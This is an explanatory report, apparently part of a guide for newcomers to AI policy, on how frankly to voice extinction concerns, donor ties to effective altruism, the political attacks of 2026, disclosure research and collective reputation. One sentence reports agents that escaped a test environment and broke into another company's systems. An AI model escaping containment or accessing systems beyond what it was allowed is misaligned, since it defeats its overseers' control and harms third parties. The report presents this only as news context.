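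As evidence, Soares cites the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares acknowledges that most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to do so publicly.

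By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. People had told the group that no lawmaker would support its campaign. García Martínez says the first ten signatories were the hardest to win over. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

The briefings rely on other people's authority. When García Martínez simply said "AI poses an extinction risk", lawmakers asked her to prove it. So she begins with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives called for reducing that risk, and lets lawmakers read the list of names. When they object that the chief executives are only advertising their products, she points to scientists with no such interest and to employees who risked millions of dollars to speak out.

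lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 signatories by May 2026, and estimates that nearly half the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. Some signatories have gone further. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with a speech that opened a debate on superintelligence in January 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

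These results show that a frank message need not scare lawmakers away, but not that it works better than a milder one, because ControlAI did not give some lawmakers a different briefing for comparison. Those who agreed to meet may also have been unusually interested. The statement that some lawmakers signed calls only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which many people with milder concerns would support. Most signatories are not ministers, and according to lgonza, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

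### The case for gradual, narrow proposals

Other people who worry about AI prefer to ask for small, specific measures, and several of them replied to Soares in the online forum discussion below *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. One argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. The companies and investors who lobbied against the bill certainly would not have. Soares recalled telling the drafters that franker wording would make the bill less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight.

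A narrow law can be useful even if it leaves the main danger in place. A reporting requirement gives officials information and experience they will need for stricter rules. It also wins support from people who care about fraud or cyberattacks and have no opinion about extinction.

Some objections concern honesty as well as tactics. One commenter, writing from the perspective of a 25% chance of disaster, could not sincerely tell officials that AI development "should stop", because many ways of stopping it might make things worse. Another warned against treating a disputed belief as obvious, because listeners need room to ask why the speaker holds it and may otherwise feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid.

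Much of this disagreement disappears if the analyst separates the concern from the proposal. The analyst can tell an official, "I think this could kill a great many people, and here is a small step I think your office could take." The analyst then has to explain why the step is so small, or the official may wonder whether the fear is sincere. Concealing the concern altogether is harder to defend, because an official who doesn't know why the analyst wants a rule may trade away the part the analyst cares about most.

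### How the two approaches look in 2026

Officials and much of the public are now used to hearing company leaders and researchers warn of catastrophe, so an analyst who mentions extinction is less likely to seem eccentric. This supports Soares, although one forum commenter thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

The US administration is a harder audience. Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that in September Trump was largely dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. Some of the president's allies use "doomer" as an insult for people who warn of catastrophe, and some also attack effective altruism. A newcomer who wants a job in this administration has good reason to worry about their old posts.

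Even so, the administration has acted on some of the same dangers through its voluntary testing scheme. This limited scheme survived industry objections that would probably have defeated a mandatory one, which supports the gradualists' case. But some Trump supporters had wanted mandatory tests, so not everyone on the president's side finds talk of severe risk ridiculous.

Think-tank analysts now seem to have a stronger case for being frank about the concern than for hiding it, partly because officials can easily find out what an analyst really thinks. How much to ask for is still an open question. Civil servants and congressional aides have less freedom to speak publicly, but they can give their boss their honest estimate in private.

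### One concern, written three ways

Suppose Jordan Lee, the imaginary export official, has published the proposed rule that would make cloud companies report customers who train very large AI models. A junior analyst at a think tank supports it. The analyst fears that a company will train a model it cannot control, and puts the chance of a resulting catastrophe at about one in ten over the next 20 years. The analyst might post this:

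*The labs WILL lose control by 2028 and then we're all dead. Anyone against the reporting rule is an idiot or a paid shill. Remember that in November.*

The post presents a one-in-ten chance over 20 years as a certainty within two years. It also insults people Lee may have to negotiate with, and its last sentence makes a technical rule sound like a campaign issue. If the analyst's profile names the think tank, a lobbyist can present the post as the think tank's opinion.

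Alarmed by the replies, the analyst might then send Lee a memo that goes too far the other way:

*Some stakeholders have raised questions about potential unintended outcomes of certain advanced computing workloads. The department may wish to consider whether greater visibility would support its objectives.*

This is uncontroversial, but Lee cannot tell from it what the analyst is afraid of. Lee might reasonably conclude that an annual survey would provide enough "visibility", when the analyst wants to know about a dangerous training run before it finishes. If Lee then finds the post, the memo will look dishonest as well as vague.

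A better briefing would state the concern, the uncertainty and the request:

*I'm worried that a company could train a model it can't control, and that in the worst case this could lead to human extinction. I'd put the chance of a catastrophe at about one in ten over the next 20 years. That is a judgement, not a measurement, and some experts think it is far too high or too low. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.*

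*The rule won't make any model safe. It would tell the department about the largest training runs while there is still time to ask questions, so I'd keep the requirement to report before a run starts. If I'm wrong about the danger, the reports could still help you find companies that are evading export controls. I work on computing policy, so for questions about how models behave you should also talk to someone who tests them.*

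Lee can disagree with the estimate and still use the advice. Lee also learns which part of the rule matters most to the analyst, and could repeat the argument to a sceptical boss. Soares might object that a reporting rule is a feeble response to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. A gradualist might move the first paragraph to the end, or save it until Lee asks why the analyst cares so much about timing.

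The careless post would still be a problem. Deleting it won't remove other people's screenshots, so the analyst should also publish a short correction. The analyst would be wise to mention the post to Lee at the start of the meeting: "You may have seen something I posted about this rule. I was rude, and I was far too sure about the date."

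## Ties to funders concerned with AI safety

An official who looks up a newcomer to AI policy may find out who pays them as well as what they have posted. Much of the money for AI safety comes from a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of what it gives away comes from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away $7 billion so far, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but only part of its giving goes to AI. The Next Web reports that about half of the $2 billion it expects to give away in 2026 will go to global health charities.

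A newcomer can depend on a safety-focused funder without meeting anyone who works there, and some ties to these funders involve no money.

| Tie | Why it might matter | How a stranger could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A fellowship pays the newcomer's salary | The newcomer may want another grant or job from the same people | The fellowship's website |
| A donor gives a grant to the newcomer's employer | The employer may avoid subjects the donor dislikes | The donor's list of grants |
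| Membership of an EA group | Members may share assumptions about which risks matter | Forum accounts, conference programmes |
| A past job at an AI company | The newcomer may own shares or hope to return | LinkedIn |
| Friends and housemates at a lab or a funder | Loyalty, and secrets that slip out at home | Mostly gossip |

These ties range from having gone to a few EA dinners at university to still owning shares in Anthropic, which could gain or lose value because of a new AI rule. Personal ties are the hardest to judge, and leaders in the field have them too. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

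### From a donor to a Senate office

The best-documented chain of ties to funders concerned with AI safety runs through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows in government and think tanks. The Washington Examiner traced it in a November 2025 article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

1. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.
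2. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries while they work in government, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows.
3. One fellow went to the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican.
4. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

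The first three steps and the bill are matters of record, but nobody has shown that the fellow had anything to do with the bill. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked. Even if the fellow had written the whole bill, a critic would still have to show that the donor's wishes made a difference, since many people who care about competition with China and have no connection to EA want tighter chip controls. Horizon had also placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so its donors were not simply staffing one party.

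### Politico's investigation of 2023

Horizon first attracted wide attention in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, write AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments.

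Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks that advise Congress. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million, almost all of its funding, and the RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million that year. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board.

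The article's critics drew broad conclusions from these facts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He overstated the case, because the money came from a foundation with ties to AI companies, not from the companies themselves.

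Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also argued that strict rules would cost the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. A spokesperson for Martin Heinrich, one of the three senators, said the fellow always worked under senior staff.

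Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's income still came from Open Philanthropy. In an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. The line about shared interests had since disappeared from Horizon's page on the fellowship, which made the denial of screening harder to believe. Still, a fellowship can reasonably look for people interested in a subject without requiring an opinion about it.

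Ordinary discretion can look suspicious when it is reported alongside funding ties. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to several people at a network of policy groups. He mentioned that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final, and analysts routinely make such requests. But Politico reported this one alongside a list of grants, including one that RAND had received in the same month as the email.

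### The attacks of 2026

By late 2025 the accusation had reached the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then its AI adviser, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and argues that much of their money comes from a small group of funders.

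In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for slower AI development, officials began attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

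A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, revealed a memo circulating in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House, accused the EA movement of putting "shrimp over families", a dig at its interest in animal welfare. The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the EA network and called their connections "the Anthropic knot". It also listed ideas likely to annoy conservatives, such as veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly linking them to Dario Amodei.

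Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, see these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. There is little sign that this has worked, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That figure also counts against Sacks's theory, because the worry now extends far beyond the people donors pay, even if donors may have helped to spread it.

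Other critics instead object to the movement's ties to the tech industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks it has grown too close to AI companies. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it as a justification for hoarding wealth. Officials may therefore suspect a newcomer with an EA background either of wanting to stifle the industry or of working for it.

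### Funding and coordination

Several news organisations wrote about the network that autumn. Mizell (2026) reported in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* that critics saw a coordinated campaign behind Coefficient Giving's grants. Crozier (2026) made a similar case in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* about organisations backed by Anthropic's allies.

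*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the Stanford Review, concludes that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown, and gives enough detail for readers to check its evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week later 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

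| What Wang documented | Why it falls short of coordination |
|---|---|
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016 | It shows a long interest in EA, not that anyone in EA asked for the letter |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund tied to the FTX exchange | FTX collapsed in 2022, before Hedley had that job |
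| Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave money in April to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds | Adler gave it months before the incident, and people who agree often support the same causes |
| Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | The institute promotes technological progress, which makes it an odd link to a slowdown campaign |

Wang shows that the organisers moved in overlapping circles, but evidence of a plot would need to be something different, such as messages agreeing on a plan or a grant that depended on somebody organising the letter. Anyone alleging a plot would also have to explain how people planned a response to an accident they could not have predicted. Some coordination is normal, because 1,300 people do not sign the same letter unless somebody organises it.

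Large totals can also mislead. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, titled its report on these donors *The $43 Billion Machine*. According to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the report counts $5.9 billion that donors have spent and $37.8 billion that they have only pledged. Coefficient Giving has given away $7 billion in its history, much of it for global health and animal welfare, so the spending figure probably includes a lot of money for causes other than AI.

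Bull Moose also claims that fellowships funded by Coefficient have "embedded" EA-aligned people across the government. The salaries are documented, but showing that the fellows are EA-aligned would require evidence of what each one believes. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on EA and export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

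### Disputed appointments

Such ties can also hurt people's chances of getting government jobs. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Christiano had pioneered a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, run a team at OpenAI and started the testing project that became METR. Two anonymous sources said staff feared that his links to EA, and to the view that the long-term future should take priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

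VentureBeat did not say whether its sources worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the site that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for parts of the job, such as assessing whether AI could help people build biological weapons. But he understood why measurement scientists might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the next month. An Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* treated the staff opposition as a rumour.

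In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but Burns lasted only a few days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised the Anthropic connection. The department gave a gentler account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying it had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through onboarding. It picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, who resigned about three months later.

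The timing suggests that the problem was Anthropic more than EA. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

Ethics rules can deal with ties to a former employer. Burns, for example, could have sold any shares and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic for a year. There is no such remedy for a belief, so the objection to Christiano was harder to answer, but an institute can publish its methods so that sceptics can check the results. Excluding everyone with either kind of tie would also exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models, because they learned to do it at an AI company.

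Junior staff face similar suspicion. The Washington Examiner singled out one Horizon fellow who had supported export controls at a House committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department. Both later received offers to go on working in government.

### What the rules require

American disclosure rules cover money much better than friendships or beliefs. Senate supervisors must report anyone who works in their office for more than four weeks while paid by someone outside the federal government. Under House guidance, offices should not give a fellow work that benefits the fellow's sponsor, except through what the fellow learns. It is unclear whether this covers a sponsor that wants a policy rather than a profit, and Stretton's complaint about Horizon depends on the answer. Federal agency officials generally have to stay out of matters that affect their own finances and,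 for a year, many matters that involve a former employer.

Think tanks have more freedom over what they disclose about their funding. An expert who testifies to a House committee must disclose federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not a grant from an American foundation. Private foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, but most other charities can keep their donors' names private. Donors can also give through an intermediary such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients. It has sent millions of dollars to Horizon, and outsiders cannot tell from its filings whose money it was.

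A newcomer can obey every rule and still surprise people, because the rules do not require full disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

### Disclose early, wait or avoid the label

Suppose a junior analyst ran an EA group at university and now draws a salary from a fellowship that Coefficient Giving funds. Jordan Lee, the imaginary export official, asks the analyst for comments on the draft rule for cloud companies.

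The analyst could disclose the tie at once: "A fellowship pays my salary, and most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, which funds a lot of AI safety work. Nobody there has seen these comments." Lee can then look for a second opinion from someone with different funding. But Lee's boss, who has read about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", might tell Lee to find another expert.

The analyst could also wait until somebody asks. This feels more natural, since few people introduce themselves with a list of donors, and it works well enough if the employer's website already names them. But Lee may not know to ask, and the first person who does may be a reporter. An incomplete answer then gets reported too, as happened to Horizon and Open Philanthropy in 2023.

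Or the analyst could say "I'm not an effective altruist". This may be true, because plenty of people take the movement's money or attend its events without sharing its philosophy. But saying so has not protected the best-known people who tried it. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and the White House memo named her anyway. Coefficient Giving changed its name, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage". Ten months after the change, Fox News still called it an effective altruism funder.

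| Choice | What a journalist might write later |
|---|---|
| Disclose early | The analyst told the department about the funding before giving any advice. |
| Answer when asked | The analyst confirmed the funding. Officials said they had not known about it. |
| Avoid the label | The analyst denies being an effective altruist but used to run a student group for the movement. |

People who learn late about a group's ties to a funder will naturally suspect that the group was hiding them. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, draws on this suspicion. Much of its case against Humans First, a group that campaigns among conservatives, rests on what the founders "did not mention". It accuses them of not advertising their day jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. People often start organisations without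 announcing their other jobs, but a group that wants conservatives to trust it should expect them to care who set it up.

Deleting a post looks worse than leaving it up. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode AI had "scrubbed" a blog post that criticised the immigration authorities. Encode replied that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. It may have removed the post for an ordinary reason, but readers had no way to know.

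Effective altruism's leaders now favour openness. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the AFP news agency that people are curious about the movement and that it can explain itself better (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). Openness is easier for Robinson, whose job does not depend on the administration, than for a junior civil servant.

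It is sensible for most newcomers to disclose funding early and decide separately whether to call themselves effective altruists (EAs). "I don't call myself an EA, but I've been to its conferences and one of its funders pays for my post" is accurate and hard to turn into a scandal. Newcomers don't need to announce every tie. Someone who lives with an employee of an AI company should tell their manager before working on that company, but they need not tell every official they meet, and they have no right to publicise their housemate's job.

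### Experiments on disclosed funding

Disclosing a funder does reduce trust somewhat, and medicine has the best evidence of how much. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (a government funder) or gave no source.

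Compared with giving no funding information, naming a drug company as the funder cut the odds of a higher rating from doctors by 37% for the trial's rigour, 29% for confidence in its results and 32% for willingness to prescribe the drug. Compared with naming a government funder, it cut the odds of a higher rating for willingness to prescribe by 48%. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount whether the methods were excellent or poor.

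Some of that caution makes sense, since a company can influence a trial in ways that a summary does not reveal. But readers discounted rigorous company-funded studies as heavily as sloppy ones. They might also discount an AI policy analyst's good evidence because of who funded it. The discount could be smaller, because a foundation does not sell what it studies, or larger among officials who have heard their own leaders attack the donor. Nobody seems to have tested how readers react to a safety-focused funder.

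Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make a person's advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and they suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know of this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or expected the guessers to discount what they said. An analyst who has told Lee about a grant still has to give balanced advice.

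Other experiments help explain why it is better to speak first. In two mock trials with a total of 405 students, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) found that damaging facts did a side less harm when its own lawyer revealed them before the opponents did. In *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton found that people often judged someone who refused to answer an embarrassing question more harshly than someone who admitted to the behaviour. Participants who had to choose for themselves often failed to foresee this and withheld the answer. These studies involved courtrooms and personal habits, so they support early disclosure only by analogy. The analogy also depends on the information coming out or its absence being noticeable, which is reasonable to assume of a grant in a public database.

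### Industry money and fair criticism

AI companies also pay for fellows and campaigns. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The arrangement is much like Horizon's, in that the money goes through a respected nonprofit, but these donors sell products that Congress might regulate. TechCongress avoids that conflict by refusing corporate money.

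The sums in electoral politics are larger. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation and competes with an OpenAI-backed one. Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* describes the rivalry. The New York Post's coverage of the Bull Moose report quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI on the "huge ecosystem" behind AI doomerism. Build American AI is itself an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors and executives.

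Safety-focused funders can no longer say as easily that, unlike companies, they have little to gain. Semafor reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for a new wave of AI philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. If Anthropic's value rises, some of the donors behind AI policy research will have more to give. These donors may sincerely want strict rules for their own company, but an analyst who depends on their grants has ties to both the industry and the safety movement, and should disclose them.

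The complaint about hidden influence can hold without a conspiracy, because a donor that funds twenty analysts who worry about catastrophe and none who worry about bias will change what Congress hears, even if all twenty are honest and nobody tells them what to write. The same applies to the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian with money from Open Philanthropy and similar donors. Fellows cannot fix this by being sincere, but it would help if Congress hired more experts of its own, as Zwetsloot says he would prefer, and if donors funded people who disagree with them.

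Checking an analyst's argument is better than dismissing it because of who funds them, though. If the analyst tells Lee that a computing threshold would miss a training run split between two data centres, an engineer can test that claim regardless of who paid for it. The grant is a good reason to ask for that test and to ask what the analyst left out, but Lee can't tell from the grant whether the threshold is right. If Lee ignored everyone whose funder has a stake in the policy, that would also exclude the cloud companies' lawyers and leave the department with almost nobody to consult.

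## When one person's mistake costs others

Officials may judge newcomers to AI policy by their funders and by their colleagues' conduct. If one analyst leaks a draft, an official may stop sharing drafts with everyone at that analyst's think tank, including people who join later. The leak has then damaged the think tank's collective reputation, meaning what outsiders expect of any member based on what other members have done.

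### Why newcomers inherit a reputation

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) was an early attempt to model mathematically how one person's behavior affects the reputation of others in the same group. Collective reputation matters when outsiders can see only part of a person's record. If they could see all of it, they could ignore the group, and nobody would gain a better reputation by behaving well if outsiders could see none of it.

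In the model, an employer meets a new worker in each period and can offer either a valuable task that a cheat could ruin or a safer, less useful one. An official has a similar choice between showing an analyst a draft rule and asking a general question. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when they gain from it. The employer sometimes finds out that a worker has cheated before. But it can't be sure that a worker with no known offences is honest, so it also considers how common cheating is in the group.

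This can lead to two stable outcomes. In an honest group, employers trust people with clean records, so people have reason to keep their records clean. In a dishonest group, employers distrust everybody, so people gain little by being honest and the distrust turns out to be justified.

In the working-paper version, Tirole (1993) modelled what happens after a single outbreak of cheating. Those who cheated have already spoiled their records, so they have less to lose and keep cheating. Employers cannot tell new arrivals from the older cheats, so the new arrivals face years of suspicion even if they behave well, and many give up on honesty too. Tirole described them as suffering from "the original sin of their elders". In the model, a brief crackdown did not restore trust, because employers first needed to see a long enough run of honest periods. Tirole presented this as an example and did not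 prove that trust is generally harder to build than to lose.

In AI policy, unlike in the model, an official can usually tell that a fellow arrived last month and had nothing to do with last year's leak. But the official may still suspect that people at the fellow's organisation talk too freely and that the fellow will pick up the habit.

Tirole also considered products such as cars, whose buyers never learn which worker made a faulty part. Buyers avoid the brand, and the firm has to find and dismiss the careless worker. A think tank is in the same position if an official knows that someone there leaked information but not who.

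### An invented example of one leak

Suppose Jordan Lee, the imaginary export official, shares sensitive information with a think tank from time to time, and then something leaks. Before the leak, Lee thought there was an 80% chance that the group was careful, in which case 1% of these exchanges would lead to a leak, and a 20% chance that it was careless, in which case 10% would. The numbers are invented.

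Lee began with odds of four to one that the group was careful. A careless group is ten times as likely to leak, so the leak divides those odds by ten, to 0.4 to one. Lee's confidence that the group is careful falls from 80% to about 29%, and Lee's estimate of the chance that the next contact leads to a leak rises from 2.8% to 7.4%.

A contact without a leak is much weaker evidence than a leak, because a careless group keeps quiet 90 times out of 100 and a careful group 99 times. Each contact without a leak therefore multiplies the odds that the group is careful by only 99/90, or 1.1.

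| Clean contacts since the leak | Lee's confidence that the group is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 63% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 25 | 81% |

The group needs about 25 contacts without a leak to get back to where it started. Even if it really is careful, there is a 22% chance of another leak during those contacts.

Lee's caution slows the recovery further. The group would need about six months to recover at one contact a week, but more than two years if Lee cuts this to one a month. If Lee refuses to share anything while the risk of a leak is above 5%, the group can never recover, because it gets no chance to show that it can keep a secret.

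An established reputation protects a group well. If Lee had been 98% sure that the group was careful, one leak would have reduced that confidence only to 83%. This is one reason a leak may do more harm in a young field, where officials have had few dealings with anyone in it, than in an old one.

Real officials don't make these calculations, and they may react more strongly to a leak that embarrassed them personally. They may also know who was responsible and blame only that person. The example mainly shows that even a reasonable official can take a long time to forgive a group for one person's mistake.

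### Who pays when scientists retract a paper

Nobody publishes a list of leaks in AI policy, but science has good records of another kind of failure, retracted papers. Authors or journals can retract a paper that turns out to be seriously wrong or fraudulent, and researchers can then count how often other scientists cite related work.

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) studied 1,104 retractions, mostly in biomedicine. It used subject keywords to find about 60,000 earlier papers on closely related topics, and compared them with 110,000 papers from the same journals and periods. After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by about 6% relative to the comparison papers. The retracted papers themselves lost about ten times as much, but the effect on related papers grew over time. New publications in the affected fields also fell, and funding from the US National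 Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

Retractions for fraud did more damage to neighbouring work than retractions for honest mistakes. Retractions for plagiarism or publishers' errors, which don't make the findings wrong, had no broad effect.

These losses may have occurred because scientists learned that a line of research was less promising than it looked and sensibly left it, or because they feared that working in a tainted field would harm their own reputations. Azoulay and colleagues found some evidence of this fear. When a paper's results were entirely unreliable, its neighbours lost more citations if the cause was fraud than if it was an honest mistake, although both left equally little to build on. Scientists in industry, who probably worry less about academic status, also reacted much less than academics. But in an earlier version, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) acknowledged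 that they could not rule out the learning explanation.

Such a reaction can go too far. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues announced that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the claim proved fraudulent, the government cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists abandoned the field. In 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that some of the team's lesser claims had pointed to useful methods, which others had been slow to explore.

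A retraction harms some co-authors more than others. Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi (2019), whose work Clancy discusses in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, compared members of the same teams after a retraction. Eminent co-authors lost few citations to their earlier papers, while less eminent ones lost substantially more, especially if they had worked with someone famous. Readers may give well-known scientists the benefit of the doubt because of their years of good work, much as Lee would forgive a group with a long record. Proven misconduct, however, tends to hurt famous scientists more than obscure ones.

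Retractions may also harm junior scientists' careers, as well as their citations. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) linked a large database of retractions to publication records and measures of public attention. They found that scientists whose papers were retracted often stopped publishing, particularly those with less experience.

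These studies support the idea that mistakes harm bystanders, and that people without much of a track record suffer most. They are a poor guide to how large the harm would be in AI policy. A retraction is public and names the authors, while an official may only suspect who leaked. Scientists can read a related paper and judge it, but an official cannot inspect an analyst's discretion in advance. But officials often know people personally, which makes it easier to tell a reliable analyst from an unreliable colleague.

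### FTX and pandemic policy

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the most damaging example in effective altruism. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. 80,000 Hours considers the collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he claimed to want to help.

Pandemic prevention was one of those areas. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, a former congressional staffer, ran a lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics, which asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future outbreaks. The Washington Post calculated that the brothers' efforts had put at least $70 million into research, campaign donations and other pandemic projects in little more than a year. When FTX went bankrupt, Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from the group, the staff of FTX's main charitable fund resigned too, and organisations expecting grants did not receive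 them. Some that had already received money risked having to repay it.

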